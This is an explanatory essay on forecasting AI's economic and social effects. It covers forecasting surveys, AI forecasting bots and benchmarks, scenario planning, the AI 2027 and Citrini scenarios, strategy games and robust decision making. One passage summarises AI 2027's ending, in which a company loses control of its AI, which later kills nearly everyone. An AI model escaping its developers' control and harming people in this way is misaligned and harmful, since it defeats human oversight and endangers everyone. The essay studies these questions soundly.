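The economists estimate a 14% chance that the rapid scenario will happen by 2030. If it doesn't happen, nobody will be able to score their forecasts about it. Asking 20 questions about the same scenario doesn't help, because there is still an 86% chance that none of them can be scored. If the 20 questions each depended on a different condition, and each condition had an independent 14% chance, there would be a 95% chance that at least one could be scored.

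If the scenario does happen, each question will have only one outcome. Growth of 5% would fall inside the range of 1.0% to 7.0%, but so would growth of 2%, and neither result would show whether the range was well chosen. The forecasts for 2050 also can't be scored for another 24 years, long after governments have had to act on them.

People may not agree on which scenario occurred, because some capabilities may arrive much later than others. At the current doubling time, the longest measured time horizon would grow from 27 hours to the five working days of the moderate scenario's coding tasks in about two months, though with a success rate of only 50%. Household robots may take much longer. The panel handles a similar difficulty with artificial general intelligence by asking when more than half of the panelists will agree that it exists. Experts gave an 80% chance that this would happen before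 2100, with 2050 as the median date if it does. A vote produces an answer, but people are then partly forecasting one another's opinions.

The measures could also lose their meaning. Some respondents wrote that GDP might not be a relevant indicator in a radically changed world, or that the United States might no longer exist.

Forecasts about policy have the same weakness. Economists thought a retraining program would add about 2.8 million people to the labor force in the rapid scenario, and 71.8% of them supported it, but they gave it only a 10% chance of becoming law. They expected a universal basic income to lower labor force participation by two percentage points, and 37.4% of them supported it, compared with 47.9% of the public. These forecasts are useful to a government that wants to know what economists believe, but they come with no record of how accurate such beliefs have been.

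The panel's latest wave, in the summer of 2026, asked about AI's possible benefits. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the forecasts for rapid progress include a ten-year increase in life expectancy. The previous wave, in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of the world's people. Scores will help little with either set of forecasts.

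Researchers can make conditional forecasts easier to check by choosing conditions that may soon be met. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters to predict how much progress would speed up, and how society would change, under several hypothetical conditions. A group this small can show where people disagree but can't establish who is right. In a larger survey, researchers could use milestones that AI is likely to pass within a year as the conditions, then score the forecasts for the following year.

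### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that guides it through research. Designs vary, but a typical one works like this:

1. A model breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries.
2. Agents search the web, read what they find and discard material that is irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several models, or several runs of one model, each estimate a probability. Many start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before.
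4. The program combines the estimates, for example by taking the median. In some systems, another model reads all the reasoning and decides.
5. The program adjusts the result to correct errors that it has made consistently in the past.

A common adjustment is Platt scaling:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the original probability and p′ the adjusted one, and the developer chooses a and b to fit past results. If a is 0 and b is 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%, while 50% stays the same. This helps a model whose forecasts are too close to 50%. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of 11 analyses by Metaculus, reports that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016.

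A forecasting bot's performance depends most on using one of the best current models, but the surrounding program helps too. In a tournament in the fall of 2025, a good program improved results about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Prize-winning bots called a model about 28 times per question, compared with seven times for the others. Simple mistakes can greatly lower a bot's score. One bot lost 80 points on a single question because it confused its units.

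Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of FutureSearch's forecasting system on whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system ran several agents, cited 212 sources and produced a forecast of 7% in five minutes for $8. A team of human superforecasters would have taken weeks and charged thousands of dollars. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Nobody will know for 14 years whether any of these forecasts was right.

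### Parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so a model can't have memorized them. Half of each round's 500 questions come from data series such as share prices, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of these, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which no system had done before.

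This came earlier than most people expected. In a survey that the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the statistician Nate Silver expects AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expects it to need one or two. In October 2025, a straight-line extrapolation of the benchmark's results put parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The extrapolation was more accurate than the survey panel, though it predicted parity, which is easier to reach than a clear win.

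The institute cautions that the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, because its superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in July 2024 and AI systems now answer different questions. The adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Failing to find a difference is also weak evidence that there is none. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, so a gap like the one observed would be common if the system and the superforecasters were equally good, and fairly common if one were slightly better.

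Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its point about teams is sound. *Not So Fast* also notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in the model's instructions.

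This last point matters more than the age of the human scores, because a system that repeats the market adds nothing to it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analyzed 423,396 forecasts and found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. None clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison is slightly unfair to the entries, because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, while the instructions contained a price ten days older. Even against the older price, three quarters of the entries on the public leaderboard did no better than copying it.

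The institute's own basic models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, on an index where answering 50% every time scores 50. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. These models had no search tools, so their scores are weak evidence about the best systems. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Both therefore seem to add some information beyond the price, but the superforecasters' result is based on only 57 market questions.

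### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus runs a fresher comparison. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) explains that developers enter bots in a tournament every four months, and a team of professional forecasters answers some of the same questions each season. On a yes-or-no question, the score between the two teams is

100 × ln(p_bots / p_pros)

where each p is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave 70% and the professionals 80%, the bots score −13.4.

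The bots' average score was between −8.9 and −20.0 in four comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports an average of −1.25 for spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer. A score of −0.26 is equivalent to giving an event 69.8% when the professionals gave it 70%. The p-value was 0.935, so the summer results provide almost no evidence that the professionals were better. However, individual professionals took the top four places on the summer leaderboard.

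These results are for a team of the ten best bots. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, equivalent to forecasting 62% when the professionals forecast 70%. Averaging doesn't remove the errors that bots share, and including weak bots gives the strong ones less weight. To get a good AI forecast, it is therefore better to spend money on finding the best few systems than on running hundreds.

Bots also did well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported in August that AI agents held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with Preseen, but the public leaderboard supports his change of mind.

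### How much of the future is chance

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, they argue that forecasts of such events have a high "irreducible error" because much of the outcome depends on chance, and that people are already close to the limit of possible accuracy.

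The Brier score shows what this means. If an event's true chance is p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Skill can reduce only the second part. For events with a true chance of 30%, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, and a forecaster who always says 40% scores 0.22. If good forecasters are usually within ten percentage points of the true chance, even a perfect AI could improve on them only slightly.

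But the true chance depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose half of a group of events have a 10% chance of happening and the other half 50%. A forecaster who can't tell the two halves apart says 30% each time and scores 0.21 on average, while one who can scores 0.17. A system that reads 212 sources in five minutes may notice differences that people miss, so the limit for an AI could be lower than the limit for a person.

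The results so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Bots improved quickly until they drew level with the professionals, and their small gain from spring to summer 2026 could easily be due to chance. But the results also fit the view that bots are still improving and will surpass people, since they would have to draw level first. Astral Codex Ten predicts that there will be good evidence for which view is right within a year and a decisive answer within two.

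Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much less convincing for forecasts of AI progress. Errors due to chance should make forecasts too high about as often as too low, but these were mostly too low. Forecasters could also have done better with public information, such as METR's doubling times.

### Questions nobody has tested AI forecasters on

AI forecasters' track record comes from questions such as who will win an election, and most of these questions resolve within months. Alexander lists other kinds of question on which their skill is largely unknown.

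About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because the systems did not fully grasp the concept. Experts told Alexander that AI was probably still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters. A new test should give a better measure of AI's performance on them within a few months.

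Causal questions are even harder. A legislator wants to know whether a tax on AI agents would itself raise unemployment, not only whether unemployment would be higher if Congress passed the tax. An AI could separate the two questions by making a forecast for every combination of the other factors, such as whether layoffs had already begun. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a panel of people but manageable for an AI.

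No one can observe what would have happened without the tax, so researchers can't score such forecasts in the real world. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilization, as a substitute. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play on many times from the same point, which reveals the decision's true effect. Success in Freeciv would show that a system understands the difference between the two types of question, but not that it knows what a tax on agents would do, because the economy doesn't have fixed rules like a game's.

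Alexander's list also includes AI progress, and the 5% forecast for a Millennium Problem is a bad sign there. One likely cause is that a model's training data ends months before people use it. If the data is nine months old and time horizons double every 3.6 months, current AI systems have horizons nearly six times as long as those of the latest systems described in the data. Searching the web helps, but the model still has to give a few recent articles more weight than everything it learned in training.

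Users also seem to trust these systems less when the answer is unwelcome. For Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centers. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen 2.2%. Alexander, whose political movement is working for such a treaty, concluded that AI forecasters were probably unreliable on this question. He may be right, but he admits that he rejected the forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his views.

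### Forecasting change caused by similar systems

At $8 a question, a government could ask 1,000 questions every week for about $400,000 a year. It could repeat them as conditions changed, while a human panel might still be discussing the first version. It could also ask about unlikely events, such as a tenfold rise in court filings. This is an advantage when the greatest danger is a kind of change that no one has asked about, although a person or a model still has to generate the question.

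Forecasts from different AI systems are less independent than they look, because most of the systems use models from the same few companies. The similar figures that FutureSearch and Preseen gave for respiratory infections may therefore confirm each other less than they seemed to. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between such models. At those levels, ten forecasts carry only as much information as 1.2 or 1.3 independent ones. A government that saw ten systems agree on a 2% risk could easily be too confident in that figure.

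*AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one leading bot includes the model Grok partly because its errors differ from those of the other models. Giving one model several roles may not be enough to make its errors differ. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Ran Five Diverse AI Agents Against Five Clones for 14 Nights*, compared five agents that had different instructions and information with five identical ones. The varied group seemed to forecast better, but he then found that a constant forecast did as well as either group. This was one person's experiment, with a badly wrong base rate, so it mostly shows how easily such comparisons can mislead.

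Market prices could spread errors further, because many AI forecasters rely on them and AI systems place a growing number of the bets. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. If bots set most prices, a bot that uses those prices will mostly be relying on other bots' forecasts. The price would then no longer be an independent check, and nobody would see this in the scores until a shared error did serious damage.

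A forecaster's worst errors are those it shares with the agents it is trying to predict. Suppose insurers use agents built on one model to settle claims, and their regulator uses a forecaster built on the same model. If the model overlooks a type of fraud, the insurers will pay the false claims and the regulator will receive no warning. Sharing a model can also help, because the regulator could test its own copies to predict what the insurers' agents will do. But it needs a different model, or a person, to judge whether those actions are wise.

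Human forecasters are worth keeping even if they are no more accurate than AI, because averaging helps more when forecasters' errors are less correlated. If a person and an AI make errors of equal size with a correlation of 0.4, averaging their forecasts cuts the typical error by 16%. With a correlation of 0.8, as between two AI systems, the cut is only 5%. The 0.4 is an assumption, and the correlation may rise as more forecasters use AI. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which help from an AI assistant made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate, so forecasters have good reason to use one. Panelists could keep their forecasts more independent by recording them before they see the AI's.

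## Scenarios and exercises

Planners write scenarios partly to find questions that nobody has yet asked forecasters. A scenario is less precise than a scored forecast, but it can connect events that have no trend line or track record, such as government reactions to an AI that could do most office work.

### From RAND to Shell

Herman Kahn, a physicist turned military strategist, developed the method at RAND in the 1950s to think about nuclear war. No two countries with large nuclear arsenals had fought such a war, so he had no past cases to average. Instead, he wrote out how a crisis might begin and escalate, and looked for the points where leaders could still change course.

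Pierre Wack brought scenarios to the oil company Shell. In *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985), he recalls that in the early 1970s most of the industry expected cheap oil and steady growth. His team asked what the exporting countries wanted. Some were earning more than they could usefully spend, so they had good reason to leave oil in the ground. Wack then showed managers that cheap oil would last only if three "miracles" happened: companies had extraordinary luck in finding new fields, exporters pumped against their own interests, and nothing interrupted supply. After war broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months.

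Planners now usually follow steps like these, here for a court system that expects AI agents to draft many more claims:

1. Name the decision. The court must decide whether to hire 100 permanent clerks.
2. List the driving forces, such as the price of agents, filing fees and public budgets, and separate what is nearly settled from what is open.
3. Choose the critical uncertainties, which are both important to the decision and hard to predict. Here they are how fast filings grow and whether the law lets agents sort them.
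4. Combine these into a few contrasting futures and explain how each could come about.
5. Test the decision in every future.

| | Agents may sort claims | Only people may sort claims |
|---|---|---|
| Filings grow slowly | The new clerks have too little to do | The new clerks handle the extra work |
| Filings grow tenfold | The clerks retrain to check the agents' work | A backlog builds up despite the new clerks |

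The court learns from this that hiring clerks would not be enough in one of the four futures and would be wasteful in another, but not how likely either future is.

### Whether scenarios improve judgment

Shell is the most famous success of scenario planning, but accounts of that success come mainly from the people who ran the program. Wack, who was one of them, admits that the first scenarios interested managers but didn't change much of what they did.

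Experiments on scenario exercises have had mixed results. *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993) found that people who worked through plausible scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities. This should help, because most people's ranges are too narrow. *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) found that a full scenario exercise made management students less sensitive to how a problem was worded.

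Scenario exercises can lead experts to overestimate probabilities. Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades scoring experts' political forecasts, asked experts to imagine in detail the different ways a country's future could unfold (*Expert Political Judgment*, 2005). The probabilities they then gave those futures added up to well over 100%. The open-minded experts, who were normally the better forecasters, inflated their estimates most, apparently because they could see how almost anything might happen.

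Both effects could come from the same process, since imagining a future makes it seem more possible. This helps people who have ignored that future, but it also inflates estimates of its probability. A planner can guard against this by checking that the probabilities of all the alternatives, including "none of these", add up to 100%.

### Why a detailed story is unlikely to come true

If a scenario has ten independent steps and each is 90% likely, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With 20 such steps, it is about 12%. Adding detail can only lower a scenario's probability, yet it often makes the scenario more convincing.

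Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In a study reported in 1983, they asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. An invasion followed by a suspension can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason. But the typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% when the scenario included an invasion, which supplied a reason for the suspension.

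The steps in a good scenario are rarely independent, so the 35% figure is too low for many scenarios. If the first step is 90% likely and each later one becomes 97% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a 68% chance. A forecast that nothing unusual will happen also requires several things to be true at once, as Wack's three miracles show, so a fair comparison between a dramatic scenario and a calm one counts the steps in both.

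### How the authors built AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-documented scenario about AI. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 until its AI surpasses people at every cognitive task in late 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI.

The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They ran about 25 role-playing exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. In the first of the scenario's two endings, a company called OpenBrain races a Chinese rival and loses control of its AI, which later kills nearly everyone. The team then wrote a more hopeful branch in which the company slows down.

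Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explained some of the choices behind it in an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan (2026), *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He and his co-authors tried to pick the most likely course for the most important developments, but they had to be specific about things nobody can predict. Lifland recalls giving the goals that the AI develops in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. By that estimate, the full story has at most a 20% chance of happening, even before any other detail is considered.

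Choosing the most likely event at every point causes a different problem, because the resulting scenario is calmer than a typical future. In Lifland's example, an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it, but it has a 52% chance of happening at least once over two years. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably had too few strange events.

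The year in the title of *AI 2027* has caused much confusion. It was the authors' modal year, the single most likely one, and their medians were later. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and less in each later year. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, and the chance of arrival after 2027 is 70%. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that events would discredit the warning just before people needed it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests treating *AI 2027* as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile for speed.

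The team also had a practical reason to keep the scenario's dates. Kokotajlo's median moved later while they were writing, but Lifland told Filan that shifting the story by a year would have taken a great deal of work. Revising a scenario takes much longer than updating a probability because the writer has to change every event that depends on the new estimate, so a long scenario can already be out of date when it is published.

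### What 200,000 copies do in the story

Unlike RAND's Agent World, *AI 2027* doesn't assume that more copies bring proportionally faster progress. In its scenario, a company called OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 in March 2027. They do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each sped up 30 times, but algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and more compute for the rest, so overall progress roughly doubles.

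AI 2027 assumes a cautious speed-up from its AI programmers. Fifty thousand programmers working at 30 times normal speed do as much work as 1.5 million at normal speed. If OpenBrain had employed 1,000 programmers before, its coding labor would have grown 1,500-fold, and Epoch AI's estimate of the penalty for duplicated work (a λ of 0.4) would imply a 19-fold speed-up. The scenario uses a much smaller figure because coding is only part of research, and somebody must still decide which experiments to run and wait for the results.

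In the scenario that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenBrain has 250,000 copies of Agent-3 by June 2027, and its algorithms are improving ten times as fast. The number of copies has risen by only a quarter, so most of the gain must come from better copies. OpenBrain has been training Agent-3 to choose promising experiments and to coordinate in large groups. The most doubtful assumption here is therefore about how quickly AI can learn research judgment. In METR's tests in November 2026, models designed new evaluations that its researchers found useless, which suggests that this skill lags behind coding.

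AI 2027 warns that its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. Until then, the forecast could mostly extend trends in compute and benchmark scores. In 2027, AI begins to change those trends by speeding up its own development. AI 2027 considers it plausible that progress that year could be up to five times faster or slower than in its scenario, so the same progress might take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

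### Grading the story against events

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the first months of the story with what had happened. It calculated a pace for each measurable prediction, where 100% means that events moved as fast as in the story and 50% means that they moved half as fast. It put the overall pace at about 65%. A preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%.

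| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualized revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October 2025 |
| AI agents act as personal assistants but few people use them at first | Largely correct |

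In the story, AI takes over coding about 21 months after publication and reaches superintelligence after about 33. At 65% of that pace, these milestones would take about 32 and 51 months, falling in late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors' own model gave slightly later dates because they expected compute and staff to grow more slowly.

The single percentage depends on several judgment calls. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. Time horizons were growing at 104% of the pace in the model the authors had meant to use, but at only 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. The estimate of how much AI speeds up research scored very low. One of the authors explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting point.

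In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. SWE-bench had been among the slowest measures, so leaving it out may explain part of the apparent acceleration. Their largest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, although they suspect the survey they chose measured this poorly.

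In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, five months earlier than in the story. Less than three months before, the chance of such a speed-up was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers sometime in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

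Events were behind the scenario's schedule on most measures in August and ahead of it on an important one in November. METR's estimate is uncertain, but the reversal shows a weakness in the pace method. The method assumes that events will follow the scenario, only faster or slower. But they can lag the scenario on benchmarks and outpace it on research, and the scenario can simply be wrong about politics.

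Readers can get a second opinion from the *AI 2027 Tracker*, which publishes evidence for and against each prediction. Its maintainer has no connection to the authors but uses their grades as one reference point, so the tracker isn't a fully independent check.

### Technology was easier to foresee than politics

Kokotajlo had tried this before. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, which describes each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded its 35 predictions for the first three years. Nineteen were completely correct, nine ambiguous or partly correct, and seven wrong. The completely correct share fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024.

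*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) sorts the essay's claims by subject. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents, then groups of agents working together. His estimate of the size of the largest training run in 2024 was also close. But he expected a surge of AI propaganda, an internet divided into ideological camps, and AI that shifts people's political views. Propaganda grew less than he had feared, the internet did not divide into those camps, and he says he was "probably just wrong" about persuasion.

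*AI 2027* describes China beginning to merge its AI research in mid-2026. Nardo points out that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another, and Lifland and colleagues also count the prediction as wrong.

Nardo argues that the successful forecasters had an advantage because they took trend lines seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. Politics, diplomacy and culture will increasingly determine what happens with AI, but they have no such trend lines. Nobody can predict by extrapolation whether the United States and China will negotiate, or whom voters will blame for lost jobs.

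The evidence for this argument is thin, mostly two scenarios with overlapping authors, and people remember the 2021 essay because its predictions were accurate. If 100 people had written such essays, the best one would look impressive even if the writers had little skill. But luck is a poor explanation for specific predictions, such as that models would write out their reasoning, and it wouldn't explain why the technical predictions were so much more accurate than the others.

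Nardo also sees a loss of precision. The 2021 essay, which Kokotajlo wrote alone, described a single path five years ahead. *AI 2027* took a team many months and looked only about two years ahead, yet it has wide ranges and two endings. The second ending is weak evidence of this loss. Lifland told Filan that the team added it to work out what success would require, and because a single ending might seem too confident. Since August, however, the team has made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, which leaves out the political response, as Nardo says.

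The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, recommends a political course in its newest scenario instead of predicting one. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A scenario like this can help officials see which agreements they would need, but nobody can grade it as a forecast.

This is discouraging for forecasters interested in large numbers of agents, because scenarios have been least accurate about how courts, firms and governments respond, which is where they would be most valuable.

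### The Citrini scenario

A story about the economy by Citrini Research and Alap Shah shook share prices in February 2026. Its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction" (reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*). The story is written as a memo from June 2028, by which time unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% (Fortune, 2026).

The story runs on a feedback loop:

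1. AI agents become good enough to replace many office workers, and firms lay them off.
2. These workers had been well paid, so consumer spending falls.
3. Firms with falling sales buy more AI to cut costs.
4. They lay off more workers, and spending falls again.

Meanwhile, AI agents that shop for the best deal destroy the profits of companies such as delivery apps and estate agents, which had relied on customers' habits or laziness. Loans to those companies go bad, followed by the mortgages of people who had seemed the safest borrowers.

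A loop like this can level off. Suppose people cut spending by 80 cents for every dollar of pay they lose, and firms cut pay by 50 cents for every dollar of sales they lose. A first round of $100 in pay cuts leads to a second of $40 and a third of $16, and the total levels off at about $167. The total would grow without limit only if firms cut pay by at least $1.25 for every dollar of lost sales.

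The main economic objection is that the money firms save goes to other people, who spend some of it. If a firm replaces $100 of labor with $20 of AI, the other $80 goes to customers through lower prices or to owners through profits. The laid-off worker used to spend $80 of the $100 in wages. Customers who spend 80% of what they save would add back $64 of that spending, while wealthy owners who spend 30% of their gains would add back only $24. The AI supplier will also spend some of its $20. Demand could therefore hold up or fall sharply, depending on who receives the savings.

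Governments could also replace lost demand by sending people money or cutting taxes. This would carry less risk of inflation than in an ordinary slump, because the economy could produce much more. The objection is strong economically but weaker politically, because a legislature may act late and would have to raise more from taxes on profits as revenue from wage taxes shrank.

The speed of change in the memo is another difficulty. If firms tried to replace so many people within two years, demand for compute would push up its price, and people would remain cheaper for much of the work. The memo describes productivity as already booming by October 2026, but the national statistics showed no such boom.

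Fortune reports that Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, answered the story within days using current economic data. Such data can show that the early steps are behind schedule, but they are weak evidence about whether the loop would work once agents became capable enough. According to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), the fall in share prices may have been the first caused partly by a self-published work of fiction. But investors could reasonably have lowered their valuations of delivery apps without expecting a recession, since lower profits for those companies would mean lower prices for everyone else.

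The useful part of the scenario is the question of who receives the savings. Growth models that report only total output don't show this, but forecasters could start measuring it now.

### What people do when they play the roles

The author of a written scenario decides what every side does, so no side can surprise the author. In a role-playing exercise, different people make those decisions, each with their own aims and only some of the facts.

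*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game *Intelligence Rising*, held over four years. Teams play governments and AI companies and decide which research to pursue and which policies to adopt. Facilitators then work out the consequences. The teams often raced one another to build more powerful AI, even though racing made the situation less stable. They also negotiated international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity repeatedly became important, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

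These observations come from the facilitators' experience, not from a controlled comparison. The facilitators also decide how capable AI becomes, so a game can't show how fast it will improve. The same applies to the exercises behind *AI 2027*. If the players ended up in a race much like the one in the story, that was only partly independent support for it, because the same authors had designed the exercise.

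There is better evidence that role-playing helps predict what people will decide. In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations*, Kesten Green (2002) gave people descriptions of six real conflicts and asked how they would end. Those who used only their judgment were right 28% of the time, and experts in game theory were right 37% of the time. When groups acted out the conflicts, their decisions matched the real ones 64% of the time.

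Acting out a conflict in a group seems to produce better forecasts than imagining each side's position. In *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and Scott Armstrong asked people to put themselves in the position of each side in nine conflicts, much as a scenario writer does. Students' forecasts were right 33% of the time and more experienced participants' 31%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups of students who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

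These were disputes between people, with a short list of possible outcomes. Nobody knows whether the advantage carries over to a crisis involving thousands of AI agents, but the method suits the political questions on which written scenarios have done badly. An exercise can also expose practical gaps that a writer would skip over. A writer can state that "the government shuts the agents down", but players have to work out who has the authority, whom to call, and what happens to the hospitals that use the same agents.

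The pace of a game can hide the danger it is meant to explore. If each round represents several months, the players always have time to confer before anything else happens. Organizers could instead let the agents keep acting while the players talk. If the players need 40 minutes to agree on a response and the agents act every minute, the response will address the situation as it was 40 moves earlier.

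## Planning and monitoring when forecasts are unreliable

A government that can't tell which future is coming may still find a plan that works tolerably well in most of them. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) explains how RAND analysts look for such plans with a method called robust decision making. They use it under deep uncertainty, when decision makers don't know or can't agree on how likely future events are, or on which model best links actions to results. AI policy involves both problems, because forecasters disagree about how long today's trends will last and economists disagree about whether another copy of an AI system counts as another worker.

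### Finding out where a plan fails

Robust decision making has four steps:

1. The people involved list their goals, the plans they could adopt and the things they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run each plan through computer models hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time.
3. They look for what the failed runs have in common.
4. They compare possible repairs and what each would cost, then revise the plan and start again.

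In 2007, RAND tested the long-range plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to part of Southern California. The plan did not account for climate change. It failed in 120 of 200 simulated futures, meaning it cost at least 20% more than expected. Three of the six uncertain factors caused the failures, but only when rainfall dropped by at least 10%, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected, all in the same future. Managers who disagreed about climate change could still discuss how to protect the plan against that combination. The share of futures in which the plan failed depends on the range of assumptions the analysts chose, so the 120 failures don't mean that the plan had a 60% chance of failing.

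A second case is closer to AI policy because it depended on what politicians would do. Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND's analysts let that payment vary from 0% to 100% of losses and found that the guarantee saved money under most assumptions. They didn't have to predict what Congress would do, which is encouraging because scenario writers have been bad at predicting governments. However, both success stories come from RAND itself, and a plan that does well in simulations can still fail in a future that no model included.

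### Three policies and three speeds of change

Planners can compare policies without probabilities by calculating each policy's regret, which is the extra loss compared with the best choice for the future that occurs. Suppose a government is choosing how to protect workers from AI. The table gives each policy's total cost in billions of dollars, including hardship among workers, with the regret in brackets. The costs are invented.

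| Policy | Slow change | Moderate change | Fast change | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep today's unemployment insurance | 10 (0) | 60 (20) | 300 (190) | 190 |
| Expand the insurance now | 30 (20) | 40 (0) | 180 (70) | 70 |
| Start a permanent basic income now | 110 (100) | 110 (70) | 110 (0) | 100 |

If change is fast, the best policy costs $110 billion and today's insurance costs $300 billion, so keeping today's insurance has a regret of $190 billion. Expanding the insurance has the smallest maximum regret.

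The government can also check how much its probabilities would have to change before it should choose a different policy. If moderate change has a 15% chance, expanding the insurance is cheapest on average whenever the chance of fast change is between 10% and about 52%. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. Someone who gives fast change that same chance and someone who gives it 40% should therefore pick the same policy, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first.

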